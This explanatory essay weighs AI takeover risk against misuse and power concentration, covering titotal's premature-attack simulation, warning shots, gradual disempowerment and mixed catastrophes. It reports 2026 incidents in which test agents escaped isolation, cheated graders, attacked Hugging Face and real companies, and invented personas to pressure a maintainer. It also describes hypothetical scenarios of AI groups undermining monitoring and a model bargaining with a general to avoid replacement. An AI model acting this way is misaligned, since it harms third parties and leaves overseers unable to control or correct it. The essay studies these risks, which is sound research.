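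Several of the reasons for expecting a misaligned AI to keep power apply equally to an AI that obeys a dictator. Such an AI can copy itself, does not age, and could go on enforcing the regime's rules after the dictator dies. The regime would also start with human workers and functioning power stations. It would still have to keep its own AI obedient and prevent anyone else from building a misaligned one.

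In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent, although only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still hopes for a successful revolt, and that hope may be rational. People living under a misaligned AI could be mistaken in the same way, or they could make the opposite mistake and resign themselves to a regime that is about to fail.

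Greaves also shows that whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. A takeover that people later reverse may not count if an existential catastrophe has to destroy most of the future's *actual* value. But if destroying most of the *expected* value is enough, a takeover can count even when people have some chance of reversing it. An estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI may therefore include some takeovers that would not permanently preempt other AI catastrophes.

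If a dictatorship can be as permanent as an AI takeover, permanence alone is not a reason to rank misalignment above power concentration. In the worked example, AI takeovers are four times as frequent as B. Suppose B is a permanent dictatorship. If every AI takeover is permanent too, misaligned AI has an 80% chance of being the final outcome and dictatorship has a 20% chance. If only a quarter of takeovers are permanent, the chances are equal. If people always regain control from AI but never from a dictator, dictatorship is certain to be the final outcome in the model.

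## Warning shots and what people do after them

Most versions of the worked example keep the hazard of a misalignment catastrophe at 0.20 a year, however often AI systems misbehave before one takes over. But people might change how they develop AI after a *warning shot*, a visible failure that shows them a danger before it becomes catastrophic. The clearest warning shot would be an AI's failed attempt to take over. If failed attempts usually come first and people respond to them well, successful takeovers will be rarer and will preempt fewer of the other catastrophes. The response could also directly raise or lower the hazards of misuse and power concentration.

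### A simulation of premature attacks

The blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that if many AIs are plotting against humanity, the first attack will almost certainly come too early. The title refers to a video of an online game in which a player called Leeroy Jenkins charges at a group of monsters while his team is still planning, and gets the whole team killed. An overconfident AI could ruin the plans of more careful ones in the same way.

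In titotal's simulation, 1,000 misaligned AIs are secretly preparing to defeat humanity. Each has to guess how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of winning, such as 80%. The right answer is ten years, and the guesses are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of two years, so about two thirds lie between eight and twelve. Each AI attacks once it has prepared for as long as it thinks it needs.

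Most of these AIs would attack at roughly the right time, but the first attack people see comes from the most overconfident one. Over many runs, the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years, and it never came close to ten years. With only ten AIs, it most often came at about 7.5 years.

The first attack comes earlier when there are more AIs because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with an extreme guess. An AI has about a one in 1,000 chance of guessing 3.8 years or less. That is negligible for any particular AI, but a group of 1,000 will include one such AI on average. Similarly, about one AI in ten guesses 7.5 years or less. If each of n AIs has a chance p of guessing t years or less, and their guesses are independent, then

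P(at least one attacks by year t) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table applies this formula to groups of different sizes. Its medians are slightly lower than the most common values that titotal reports.

| Number of AIs | Median date of the first attack | Chance that none attacks before year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |
| 3 | 8.4 years | 13% |
| 10 | 7.0 years | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 years | Practically zero |

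titotal also tried a version in which companies release the AIs over five years, and the later ones are both more capable and better at judging their own chances. The preparation an AI needs falls from ten years to one over that period. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the attacker had typically prepared for 7.6 years less than it needed. The weaker AIs had a head start, and the better ones arrived too late to stop them from giving everyone away.

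The simulation shows that the first attack comes early, but it leaves out the chance that an early attack succeeds. If each premature attack has a 20% chance of success, and people take the danger seriously only after three failures, there is a 49% chance that one of the first three attacks succeeds. So titotal's argument also requires that badly prepared AIs be easy to defeat, or that people react to the first attack.

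### When the first attack might succeed

The AIs in the simulation make their mistakes independently, but copies of one model with the same information would probably make the same mistake. If a shared error accounted for 90% of the variance in their guesses, the first of 1,000 AIs would attack after about 8 years on average, instead of 3.5. If they shared the whole error, they would all attack at the same time, and would be as likely to wait too long as to strike too early. An attack by 1,000 AIs together would also be harder to defeat than one by a single AI.

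Copies may also have less reason to hurry. titotal expects early attacks partly because an AI that waits might lose its chance to a rival with different goals. But an AI that expects its successors to share its goals can leave the takeover to them. titotal replies that developers will probably train thousands of AIs in very different ways, and that even a few unreliable ones would make it hard for the rest to trust one another. This reply is more convincing if several companies build advanced AI independently than if they all use much the same method, as Carlsmith thinks they may.

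An AI might also allow for its own errors by waiting until it was almost certain of victory, so that it could misjudge its chances badly and still win. titotal accepts that some AIs might be this cautious but sees no reason to think all of them would be. In the earlier example based on Carlsmith's framework, an AI that valued obedient work at 60 and control of the world at 100 needed a 60% chance of success. If its developer was about to delete it, and its remaining work was worth only 5 to it, a 5% chance would be enough. AIs that expect people to replace them soon are therefore the most likely to attempt a takeover at poor odds.

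If AIs learn to judge their own strength accurately before they are strong enough to take over, they will not try until they can succeed. This could happen even if every ability improves gradually. titotal expects judgement to lag behind other abilities, partly because even intelligent people hold foolish beliefs, and an AI can be excellent at mathematics but poor at geopolitics.

Finally, AI might improve so quickly that it goes from harmless to unstoppable before any AI attacks and fails. titotal concedes that the argument does not work in that case, though weaker AIs might still attack before the sudden improvement began. In another version of the simulation, fast improvement favors the AIs. Companies release them over fifty years, during which the preparation they need falls from a hundred years to one and their guesses become very accurate. A later AI attacks fully prepared while the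 early ones are still preparing. But when titotal started with AIs that needed seventy years instead of a hundred, the first attack was premature again.

### Warnings that people misread

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that failed attacks will help much even if they happen. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots". They argue that an AI that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to switch it off. In their view, any disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and the survivors might draw the wrong lesson from it.

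Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might argue that the real danger was always the wrong people using AI, and that they urgently need to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have noticed. Both arguments would lead to more capable AI, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares most want to prevent.

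They also think people will get used to AI misbehavior before it becomes dangerous. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence may do less than a tenth of the damage. Its attempts to escape may be rare, incompetent and confined to artificial tests. By the time a later model tries a little harder, such attempts will no longer be news.

Even people who take a failure seriously may not be able to learn from it. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and redesign it. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot trace failures this way, because they train their models rather than designing each part. They can train a model to misbehave less often, but they may not know why it misbehaved.

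titotal considers the possibility that a laughably bad first attack would make people complacent. If stronger attacks kept following it, titotal thinks, people would eventually understand. That seems likely if the attacks kill people and grow steadily worse. But someone who hears that a guard stopped an intruder can conclude either that the building is in danger or that the guard is good enough, and the same goes for failed attacks by AI.

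The early warnings may also concern misuse rather than misalignment. titotal applies the simulation's reasoning to people who want to use AI to seize a small country. A group that believes exaggerated claims about AI would attack years before a realistic one, fail, and alert the government. With only one or two such groups, this effect would be weak. But many more people want to rob a bank or take over a company than to rule the world, and weaker AI would be enough for them. The public would then hear a lot about AI-assisted crime before any AI tried to take over, which would make the misreading that Yudkowsky and Soares fear more likely.

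### The incidents of 2026

Several AI systems attacked real organisations in 2026, and their developers and testers published unusually detailed accounts. All the cases below happened during tests of hacking ability, in which the models ran without some of the public versions' safeguards.

The largest one began at OpenAI, which was running AI agents through a difficult set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. In July they broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages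 and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to pass their tests. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve properly, and they had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. They believed that the automated grader would also check how they got those answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's grader made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

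The agents obtained limited private data and login details from Hugging Face, and copied some private test material to a public page. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, but called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It paused one kind of training for the models it planned to release next and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also isolated its test systems more strictly and began requiring automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning during such tests. Staff must now pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

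Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, a team at the company saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team dealt with an outage that the agents had caused, but the leaders in charge did not know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

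On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it later found a fourth. An outside contractor had built the tests, and Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and which then used stolen login details to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. In a third, an unreleased model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real.

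Anthropic found no sign that the models had worked together, tried to hide what they had done or pursued goals beyond the exercise. It notified the affected organisations, improved its monitoring, set new requirements for outside testers and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.

An August *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It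 found no real-world harm and stopped the tests within about an hour of the alarm. It has since been tightening internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

These reports mostly describe changes that the companies and AISI made to their own testing. According to The Record, the disclosures "rattled policymakers" and raised broader questions for governments about who is liable and what companies must disclose. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* pointed out that OpenAI's safety policy already promised to halt development if a model reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked whether this model had reached that level.

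### Lessons about warnings

The incidents support titotal's view that capable AI can act foolishly. Hundreds of agents attacked a company for no benefit, and Claude Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence otherwise. If a future AI with larger goals judged its situation this badly, it might well attack too early.

They are evidence against the simulation's assumption of independence, though. OpenAI's agents spread the same mistaken belief about the grader and then worked together because of it. But some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack wrong, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. So agents built from a few similar models can share errors and coordinate, as critics of titotal's argument would expect, but a large group may also include some that object.

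Anthropic's change of interpretation shows that warnings can be hard to understand. In July the company described its first three cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. By September it had concluded that the cases involved two kinds of misalignment: Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, and had been reckless about possible harm. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but still carried out the attack unless the evidence was unambiguous.

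Finding the cause was harder still. Anthropic looked for the origin of this biased reasoning in its training and found no single source. OpenAI did better in some respects, finding for example that such cheating had become more common during the training of a model that contributed to the one mainly responsible. This is some progress toward an investigation like the one after the Apollo fire, but still far from identifying a specific cause such as a faulty wire. METR has since called for outside investigators to get much deeper access after such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data.

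The evidence is mixed on whether the warnings have led to safer models. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But AISI's blog reported in September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results come from simulations, and the models may behave differently in the real world.

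In every incident the agents were trying to complete a task that people had given them. None was a failed takeover, and none required people to win back control of a country or an industry. The incidents are therefore not direct evidence of how often an AI would seek lasting power, or of whether people could stop one that did. They also do not refute the claim that superintelligences give no warning, because the models were not superintelligent. AISI cautions that it saw a few events under unusual conditions and cannot say how likely such events would be elsewhere.

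Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who investigated the OpenAI incident, draws a more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compares the incident with the cheating that AI developers had reported six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or looked up an answer. She thinks the agents' behavior had moved "more than 50% of the way" from that cheating to a takeover in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception. She expected that within six months the best agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of AIs running inside an AI company.

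In Cotra's scenario, such a group would recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. It could then gain control of the company as staff handed over more work, and finally seize hard power once governments and armies depended on its systems. She fears the next such group will hide better, so the July incident might be the last clear warning. Some readers were not convinced. One listed methods of takeover, including nanotechnology and a sudden coup by robots, and thought most would be unavailable within six months. Another suggested the agents' behavior might reflect only a very strong drive to finish their tasks.

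A drive to finish tasks could still cause a catastrophe if the task were large enough and the agents capable enough. But for Cotra's scenario to reach its later stages, misbehavior would have to jump again, and companies and governments would have to hand over real control. The handover might take years, during which people outside the company could still misuse AI or seize power.

### What makes people act

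Whether a failure leads people to restrain AI development depends on several things besides the damage it does. It has to happen while there is still time to respond. People have to notice it, which is more likely if it is sudden and they can see or feel the harm. It should also surprise them, since an expected failure may not change their minds. They have to blame AI for it and conclude that they want less powerful AI rather than more. Somebody also has to have a workable policy ready.

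An AI-assisted pandemic would be terrifying, but people might never learn that AI had played a part. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, and a virus designed with AI might carry no trace of the AI. Even if investigators proved that AI was involved, the pandemic would give governments a reason to use more AI for vaccines and early detection.

It may be easier to prove that AI was involved in a cyberattack on water or electricity supplies, but many people already expect such attacks. If they worsened gradually, the public might never demand a change. Everyday disruption affects the public's response more than technical sophistication does. For example, the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States and had a larger public impact than attacks that briefly cut off electricity in Ukraine.

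By these standards, the Hugging Face incident was a useful warning for specialists but a weak one for the public. It was sudden, it surprised even an expert investigator, and records of the agents' actions left little doubt about their role, but few people felt any harm. OpenAI's pause in training shows that a company may make a considerable sacrifice in response to such a warning, but not that a government would require every company to do the same.

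COVID is a discouraging precedent because the need for action seemed so clear. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. They argue that even a modest chance that such research had caused the pandemic was a strong reason to ban the riskiest experiments. As of August 2025 there was no global ban, and the issue had become more political.

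Part of the huge US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 was unrelated to them. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, although the attackers had been based mainly in Afghanistan. Some US officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that politicians who already want to ban superintelligence could use a smaller AI disaster in a similar way. But officials who already want more surveillance, a larger military AI programme or fewer limits on their own power could do the same.

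### How a response changes the other risks

In the worked example, suppose a warning shot at the end of year 2 changes the hazards for the remaining eight years. A still permanently prevents B. The chances in the table cover all ten years, so they include the 39% of cases in which the misalignment catastrophe (A) or B happens before the warning.

| Hazards after the warning | A first | B first | Neither |
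|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 73% | 18% | 8% |
| A halves | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| A halves and B doubles | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| A and B both halve | 62% | 16% | 22% |
| Only B halves | 76% | 13% | 10% |
| A rises by half and B doubles | 75% | 22% | 2% |

If the warning's only effect is to halve the misalignment hazard, B's chance rises from 18% to 22%, because fewer takeovers preempt B. Successful alignment research raises B's chance in the same way. The world is still safer overall, because the chance that neither catastrophe happens more than doubles.

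B's chance rises much further, to 32%, if the response also doubles B's hazard. This is a serious possibility when B is a lasting seizure of power. After an AI attack that killed thousands, a government might give its leader emergency powers over data centres and communications, and move all advanced AI development into one secret national project. That could help it find and stop misaligned systems. But it would also give control of the best AI to a few people whom outsiders could not easily check, as in one of the routes to an AI-enabled coup. A leader who did not want to give up office could use the same powers against political opponents.

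Limits on who may use advanced AI are more promising against misuse. If they halve B's hazard along with A's, B's chance falls to 16%. With A's hazard halved, B's hazard has to fall by about 30% to keep B's chance at its original 18%.

Limits that apply only to the leading companies' models may not work for long. AISI tested two recent Chinese models that anyone can download and found that they could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data. AISI found this effective for downloadable biological models, but further training might restore some of the dangerous abilities.

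A single response can have opposite effects on misuse and power concentration. Suppose a national AI project halves the misalignment hazard, halves the hazard of a pandemic attack by keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, and doubles the hazard of a coup by its leaders. If pandemic attacks and coups each start at a hazard of 0.05 a year, the chance within ten years, considered separately, would be 16% for a pandemic attack and 32% for a coup. A forecast that combined the two as "human misuse" would hide this difference.

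The row in which only B halves shows what could happen if people misread a warning shot in the way Yudkowsky and Soares fear. After an AI-assisted terrorist attack, people might restrict access to dangerous models and improve defences against disease but do nothing about misalignment. The chance of B would fall to 13%, while the chance that a misaligned AI comes first would rise from 73% to 76%. Misuse would then look like a solved problem, although it could still cause catastrophes, some of which misaligned AI would preempt.

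A race to build defences could raise the risk from every pathway. Governments that feared AI attacks might pay for more capable hacking tools, train them quickly and connect them to vital systems. Each tool would give its owners new ways to attack, criminals might steal it, and it might be misaligned. titotal recognises that a successful AI-assisted attack on one country could set off an arms race among its neighbours, and the Windows on Theory scenario described earlier becomes dangerous partly because of such fears. If a race raised the misalignment hazard by half and doubled the hazard of B, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes would be only 2%. The chance of B would be 22%, the same as after a response that halved the misalignment hazard and left misuse alone, so it is a poor measure of whether people responded well.

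Not all defensive work has this effect. Repairing software flaws makes attacks harder for both rogue AIs and criminals. Strict security around the most capable models makes it harder for them to copy themselves out and for spies to steal them. Outside investigators with full access might also notice if a company's leaders had trained a model to serve their own interests. Monitoring that reports only to those leaders would give much less protection against a coup, since they could ignore the alerts or turn the monitoring off.

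## Misaligned AI and human misuse in the same catastrophe

Preemption makes sense only if the pathways to catastrophe are separate. The worked example assigns separate hazards to the misalignment catastrophe (A) and the other catastrophe (B), and assumes that only one can come first. Some deaths don't fit that scheme. Treatment for leukaemia can weaken a patient's immune system so much that the patient dies of an infection a healthy person would have survived. It would be odd to say that the infection preempted the leukaemia, because the leukaemia, through its treatment, helped cause the death.

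Misaligned AI and human misuse could together cause a catastrophe that neither would have caused alone, or one far more damaging than either would have caused alone. This differs from an overdetermined catastrophe, in which either cause would have been enough.

### Sudden catastrophes and accumulated ones

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* one begins with smaller harms that gradually weaken society, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She thinks most writing on the subject assumes the decisive kind. Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination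 of events whose total effect is bad.

She treats the world as a system whose economic, political and military parts depend on one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others, grows as it meets other disturbances, and at some threshold tips the whole system into a different state. The failure of one power station, for instance, can overload the rest of a grid. A superintelligence would be a single source of disturbance with access to almost everything, and each resource it gained would help it gain the next. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disturb a few parts. None of them threatens civilisation on its own, but together they leave it less able to correct the next failure.

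Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, governments spy on everyone, and small laboratories use AI to make pathogens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail, divided populations resist attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

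This catastrophe combines several pathways. The cyberattack is misuse, the surveillance helps to concentrate power, and the failing hospital systems are closer to misalignment. Suppose that such an attack had a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse in a healthy society, and that each of five earlier harms doubled that chance. With all five, the chance would be 32%, and preventing any one of them would halve it to 16%. Each harm could therefore be counted as responsible for half of the risk, but the five shares would then add up to 250%.

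One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has always recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 quickly grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. This is good evidence that a collapse could spread everywhere, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, since the world economy was growing again by 2021.

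Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in scenarios like Kasirzadeh's every feedback makes things worse, as though people would not resist the decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Such resistance could slow the accumulation of harms or reverse some of them. Jedlička still doesn't conclude that the future is safe, because he thinks people who live off the AI industry may come into conflict with people who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it, and that fear of advanced AI could be as disruptive as the AI itself. Such a conflict could be the trigger Kasirzadeh has in mind.

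Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses the distinction to criticise a model in which humanity survives AI if any one of several barriers holds. In that model, people need not worry about the other dangers if AI progress stalls for technical reasons. Vredenburgh points out that a stall would not remove accumulated risk, because the AI already in banks, ministries and armies could keep weakening them.

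She compares this to a financial crisis. For decades banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. Risks from AI may likewise accumulate while producing few of the warning shots that could lead people to restrain it.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of society without any collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue roughly as follows:

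1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote, choose what to buy and decide which ideas to pass on.
2. They also serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
3. As AI gets better and cheaper than people at this work, including the work of making decisions, competition pushes companies and governments to replace them.
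4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people's votes and purchases count for less.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others. For example, companies run largely by AI could use their wealth to obtain laws that suit them.
6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

No step requires an AI to plan a takeover or a person to plan a coup. Kulveit and his co-authors compare the result to states that depend on oil revenue. These states depend little on their citizens' work, so they have less reason to educate or listen to them. A government funded by taxes on automated companies would be in much the same position. Its citizens could still revolt, but revolts have often succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, and AI security forces might not refuse.

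Some early research looks at how individuals lose influence when they use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with language models for cases in which the AI leaves someone with a distorted view of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. It does not treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself. If teams of people and AI with such distorted values outcompeted people working alone, the effect could spread through the economy. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that repeated everyday use of chatbots could have cumulative effects like those of social media, but presents this as a possible scenario, not as evidence that it is happening. Much more would have to happen before bad advice to individuals resulted in governments that ignore their citizens.

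The process could be gradual and still become permanent, because each step makes the earlier ones harder to undo. After twenty years of automated tax collection, there may be nobody left who knows how to collect taxes. A country that put people back in charge would fall behind its rivals, and the companies that stood to lose would oppose the change. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people still vote and hold office, but real power has moved to automated processes. On its account, the loss becomes irreversible once people can no longer contest decisions, a point that could pass without anyone noticing.

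Tom Davidson, who studied AI-enabled coups, doubts that everyone would lose power this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if nobody earned wages, the income would go to the people who owned the companies and machines. They could have AI invest their money, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Most people might lose their influence, but the owners, senior officials and heads of AI companies would keep theirs.

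Davidson also finds it hard to see how a few dozen people with honest superintelligent advisers would disempower themselves through competition. He guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Because the process is slow, he thinks people could study it as it unfolded and use AI to help them respond.

History partly supports the other side. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it, and the owners might not always control that state.

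The kings' loss of power was less gentle than it seems, though. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II fled when his opponents invited a foreign army, both more than a century before British monarchs settled into a ceremonial role. If the owners of AI lost power in a similar way, something much closer to an ordinary takeover would happen along the way. Davidson's objection seems strong for the people at the top but weak for everyone else, which makes gradual disempowerment look more like a route to power concentration than an alternative to it.

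### Whether a slow loss of power would prevent a coup

To preempt a coup, misaligned AI has to cause its catastrophe before the coup happens. But gradual disempowerment may not happen at a particular time. If people lose influence steadily over 30 years and a president seizes power in year 12, it is unclear whether the coup came before, during or after the catastrophe.

While AI systems are gradually taking over the work of the state, they probably make a coup easier. They replace the soldiers and tax inspectors who might have refused illegal orders, but a president still has the formal authority to give those orders. An aspiring dictator would have nothing left to seize only once the AI systems had stopped following anybody's orders on important matters.

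Suppose the hazard of a coup is 0.05 a year without gradual disempowerment, and that gradual disempowerment doubles this hazard for twenty years and then makes coups impossible. The chance of a coup is then 86%, all of it within the twenty years. Without gradual disempowerment, the chance would be 63% after twenty years and would reach 86% only after forty. In this example, gradual disempowerment would eventually preempt some coups, but over any period shorter than forty years it would cause more coups than it prevented.

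Gradually handing control to AI systems could also make a sudden takeover by misaligned AI easier. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, imagines that before anything goes badly wrong, AI systems already run factories, data centres and most investment firms, and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people can't follow what is happening. Christiano expects this even in his optimistic scenarios. Many of these systems, including the monitors, might then turn against people at the same time. An AI that already ran the police and army would have much less to seize. A catastrophe could therefore build gradually for twenty years and end suddenly, with the AI systems following orders until the last week.

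### Three mixed cases

When a catastrophe has two causes, asking what would have happened without each one is more useful than asking which came first. The answers vary a lot between cases.

In one scenario, a president uses AI systems to arrest the legislature and take command of the army. The systems are misaligned, but they cooperate because the coup gives them weapons and removes the people who might have noticed the misalignment. Five years later they stop obeying the president and take over. If the systems had been aligned with the president's wishes, the president would still be in power, and most people would have lost their freedom anyway. Without the coup, there would have been no dictatorship, and the AI might never have got control of an army.

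The AI takeover preempts only the later years of the dictatorship. Preventing the coup protects the public from both the dictatorship and the takeover, while fixing the misalignment mainly protects the president. The exception is if the AI could have taken over without the coup, in which case preventing the coup may not protect the public from a takeover.

It may also be impossible to say when the AI took over. Perhaps its victory was certain from the day of the coup, and it kept the president in office because foreign governments preferred to deal with a person. The president would have felt in charge for five years. A forecaster looking at the country would record power concentration in year 1 and misalignment in year 6.

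In another case, nobody is deceived. An AI company is about to replace a model that has developed goals of its own, and a general is fighting a civil war. Neither the model nor the general could succeed alone, so the model offers to help with hacking and strategy, and the general promises it data centres that the company can't reach.

An aligned model would have had nothing to gain from the bargain. The general could still have won with an obedient model, but only by stealing one or finding a company willing to supply it. Whether removing the general would have helped depends on how many others might have accepted the model's offer. If the model could approach ten such people, and each had an independent 30% chance of agreeing, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did. Arresting one of them in advance would lower that only to 96%. But if only this general had suitable data centres,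 an arrest would end the plan. The legal contracts that MacAskill wants people to offer AIs might also help, since they would give AIs an alternative to deals like the one with the general.

In the last case, the AI is very capable but passive. It doesn't form its own plans or understand what power could do for it, so the usual argument that an AI would try to take over does not apply. But people can supply both. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had no goals, and its makers did all the planning. An intelligence agency could similarly choose targets for a capable but passive hacking system, decide when it should stay hidden, and protect it from investigators.

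If the system does what the agency wants, this is ordinary misuse without misalignment. It becomes a mixed case if the system carries out its task in a way the agency doesn't want. Suppose the agency tells it to disable an enemy's payment network. The system disables software that banks all over the world depend on, because that is the surest way to satisfy the instruction, and the agency hides the operation until it is too late to stop. Removing either cause would have prevented the global catastrophe, since the system would not have acted without the agency's instruction, and an aligned system would have kept the damage within one country.

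A catastrophe that combines misaligned AI and human misuse could come early, since it needs less from the AI than a takeover does. But people can direct only a limited number of systems at once, and their messages and purchases leave evidence that police or rival agencies could find.

### Treating misuse and misalignment as one problem

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people who misuse them will mostly do so by telling them to act on their own, and that after that first step the systems may behave just like misaligned AI.

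Much of the technical work on misalignment and misuse also overlaps. A company needs nearly the same equipment to watch for misbehaving AI as to watch for malicious users. An AI that behaves well until it sees a chance to betray its developers poses a similar problem to an AI with a *backdoor*, a secret trigger that someone has hidden in it to change its behavior. In both cases, researchers have to find rare inputs that make the AI behave very differently. Hidden messages between AIs resemble *jailbreaks*, requests worded to get around a model's safety training, because both are inputs that lead an AI to do something bad.

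Ngo suggested thinking instead about *misaligned coalitions*, groups of people and AIs that try to gain power illegitimately. A coalition could be a terrorist group, a law-breaking corporation or something larger. He said that most of the time "we don't need to know who's in charge" of a coalition, and he thought its size mattered more. Releasing AI models openly might help terrorists make biological weapons. But if the main danger is a state's weapons programme, which will have powerful AI anyway, open release might do more good than harm by helping everyone else defend themselves.

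This fits the president and the general well, because people could try to stop them without first settling which partner was using the other. It is a poor fit for gradual disempowerment, where there may be no group trying to gain power. It also doesn't clearly fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were mainly trying to learn how a test was graded.

The main reply is that misalignment and misuse need different remedies even when their warning signs are the same. The threat of prison may deter a general but would not deter most imaginable AIs. Retraining might fix a misaligned model, but it won't make a president less ambitious, and a more obedient model could make the president more dangerous. Keeping a model away from the public protects against terrorists but not against the model itself or the executives who control it. Monitoring that reports only to a company's leaders is of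 little use if those leaders are the ones misusing the model.

Kasirzadeh also recommends different remedies for decisive and accumulative risks. She would guard against a superintelligence with central controls like those on nuclear weapons, and against accumulated harms with many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find. Vredenburgh adds stress tests like those central banks run on commercial banks. These could show how well a hospital system or power grid would cope with a shock, whatever its cause. Ngo's proposal is therefore most useful for detecting threats and building general defences. People still need to distinguish misalignment from misuse when they decide whom to arrest, which models to retrain and whom to trust with the controls.

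### Counting a joint catastrophe

Joint catastrophes also change the arithmetic of the worked example. Suppose A and B still have hazards of 0.20 and 0.05 a year, but some catastrophes count under both because they require both misaligned AI and misuse. Suppose also that the first catastrophe of any kind permanently prevents the others.

| Hazard of a joint catastrophe | First catastrophe involves misaligned AI | First catastrophe involves misuse | Any catastrophe | Misuse catastrophe if alignment is solved |
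|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 18% | 92% | 39% |
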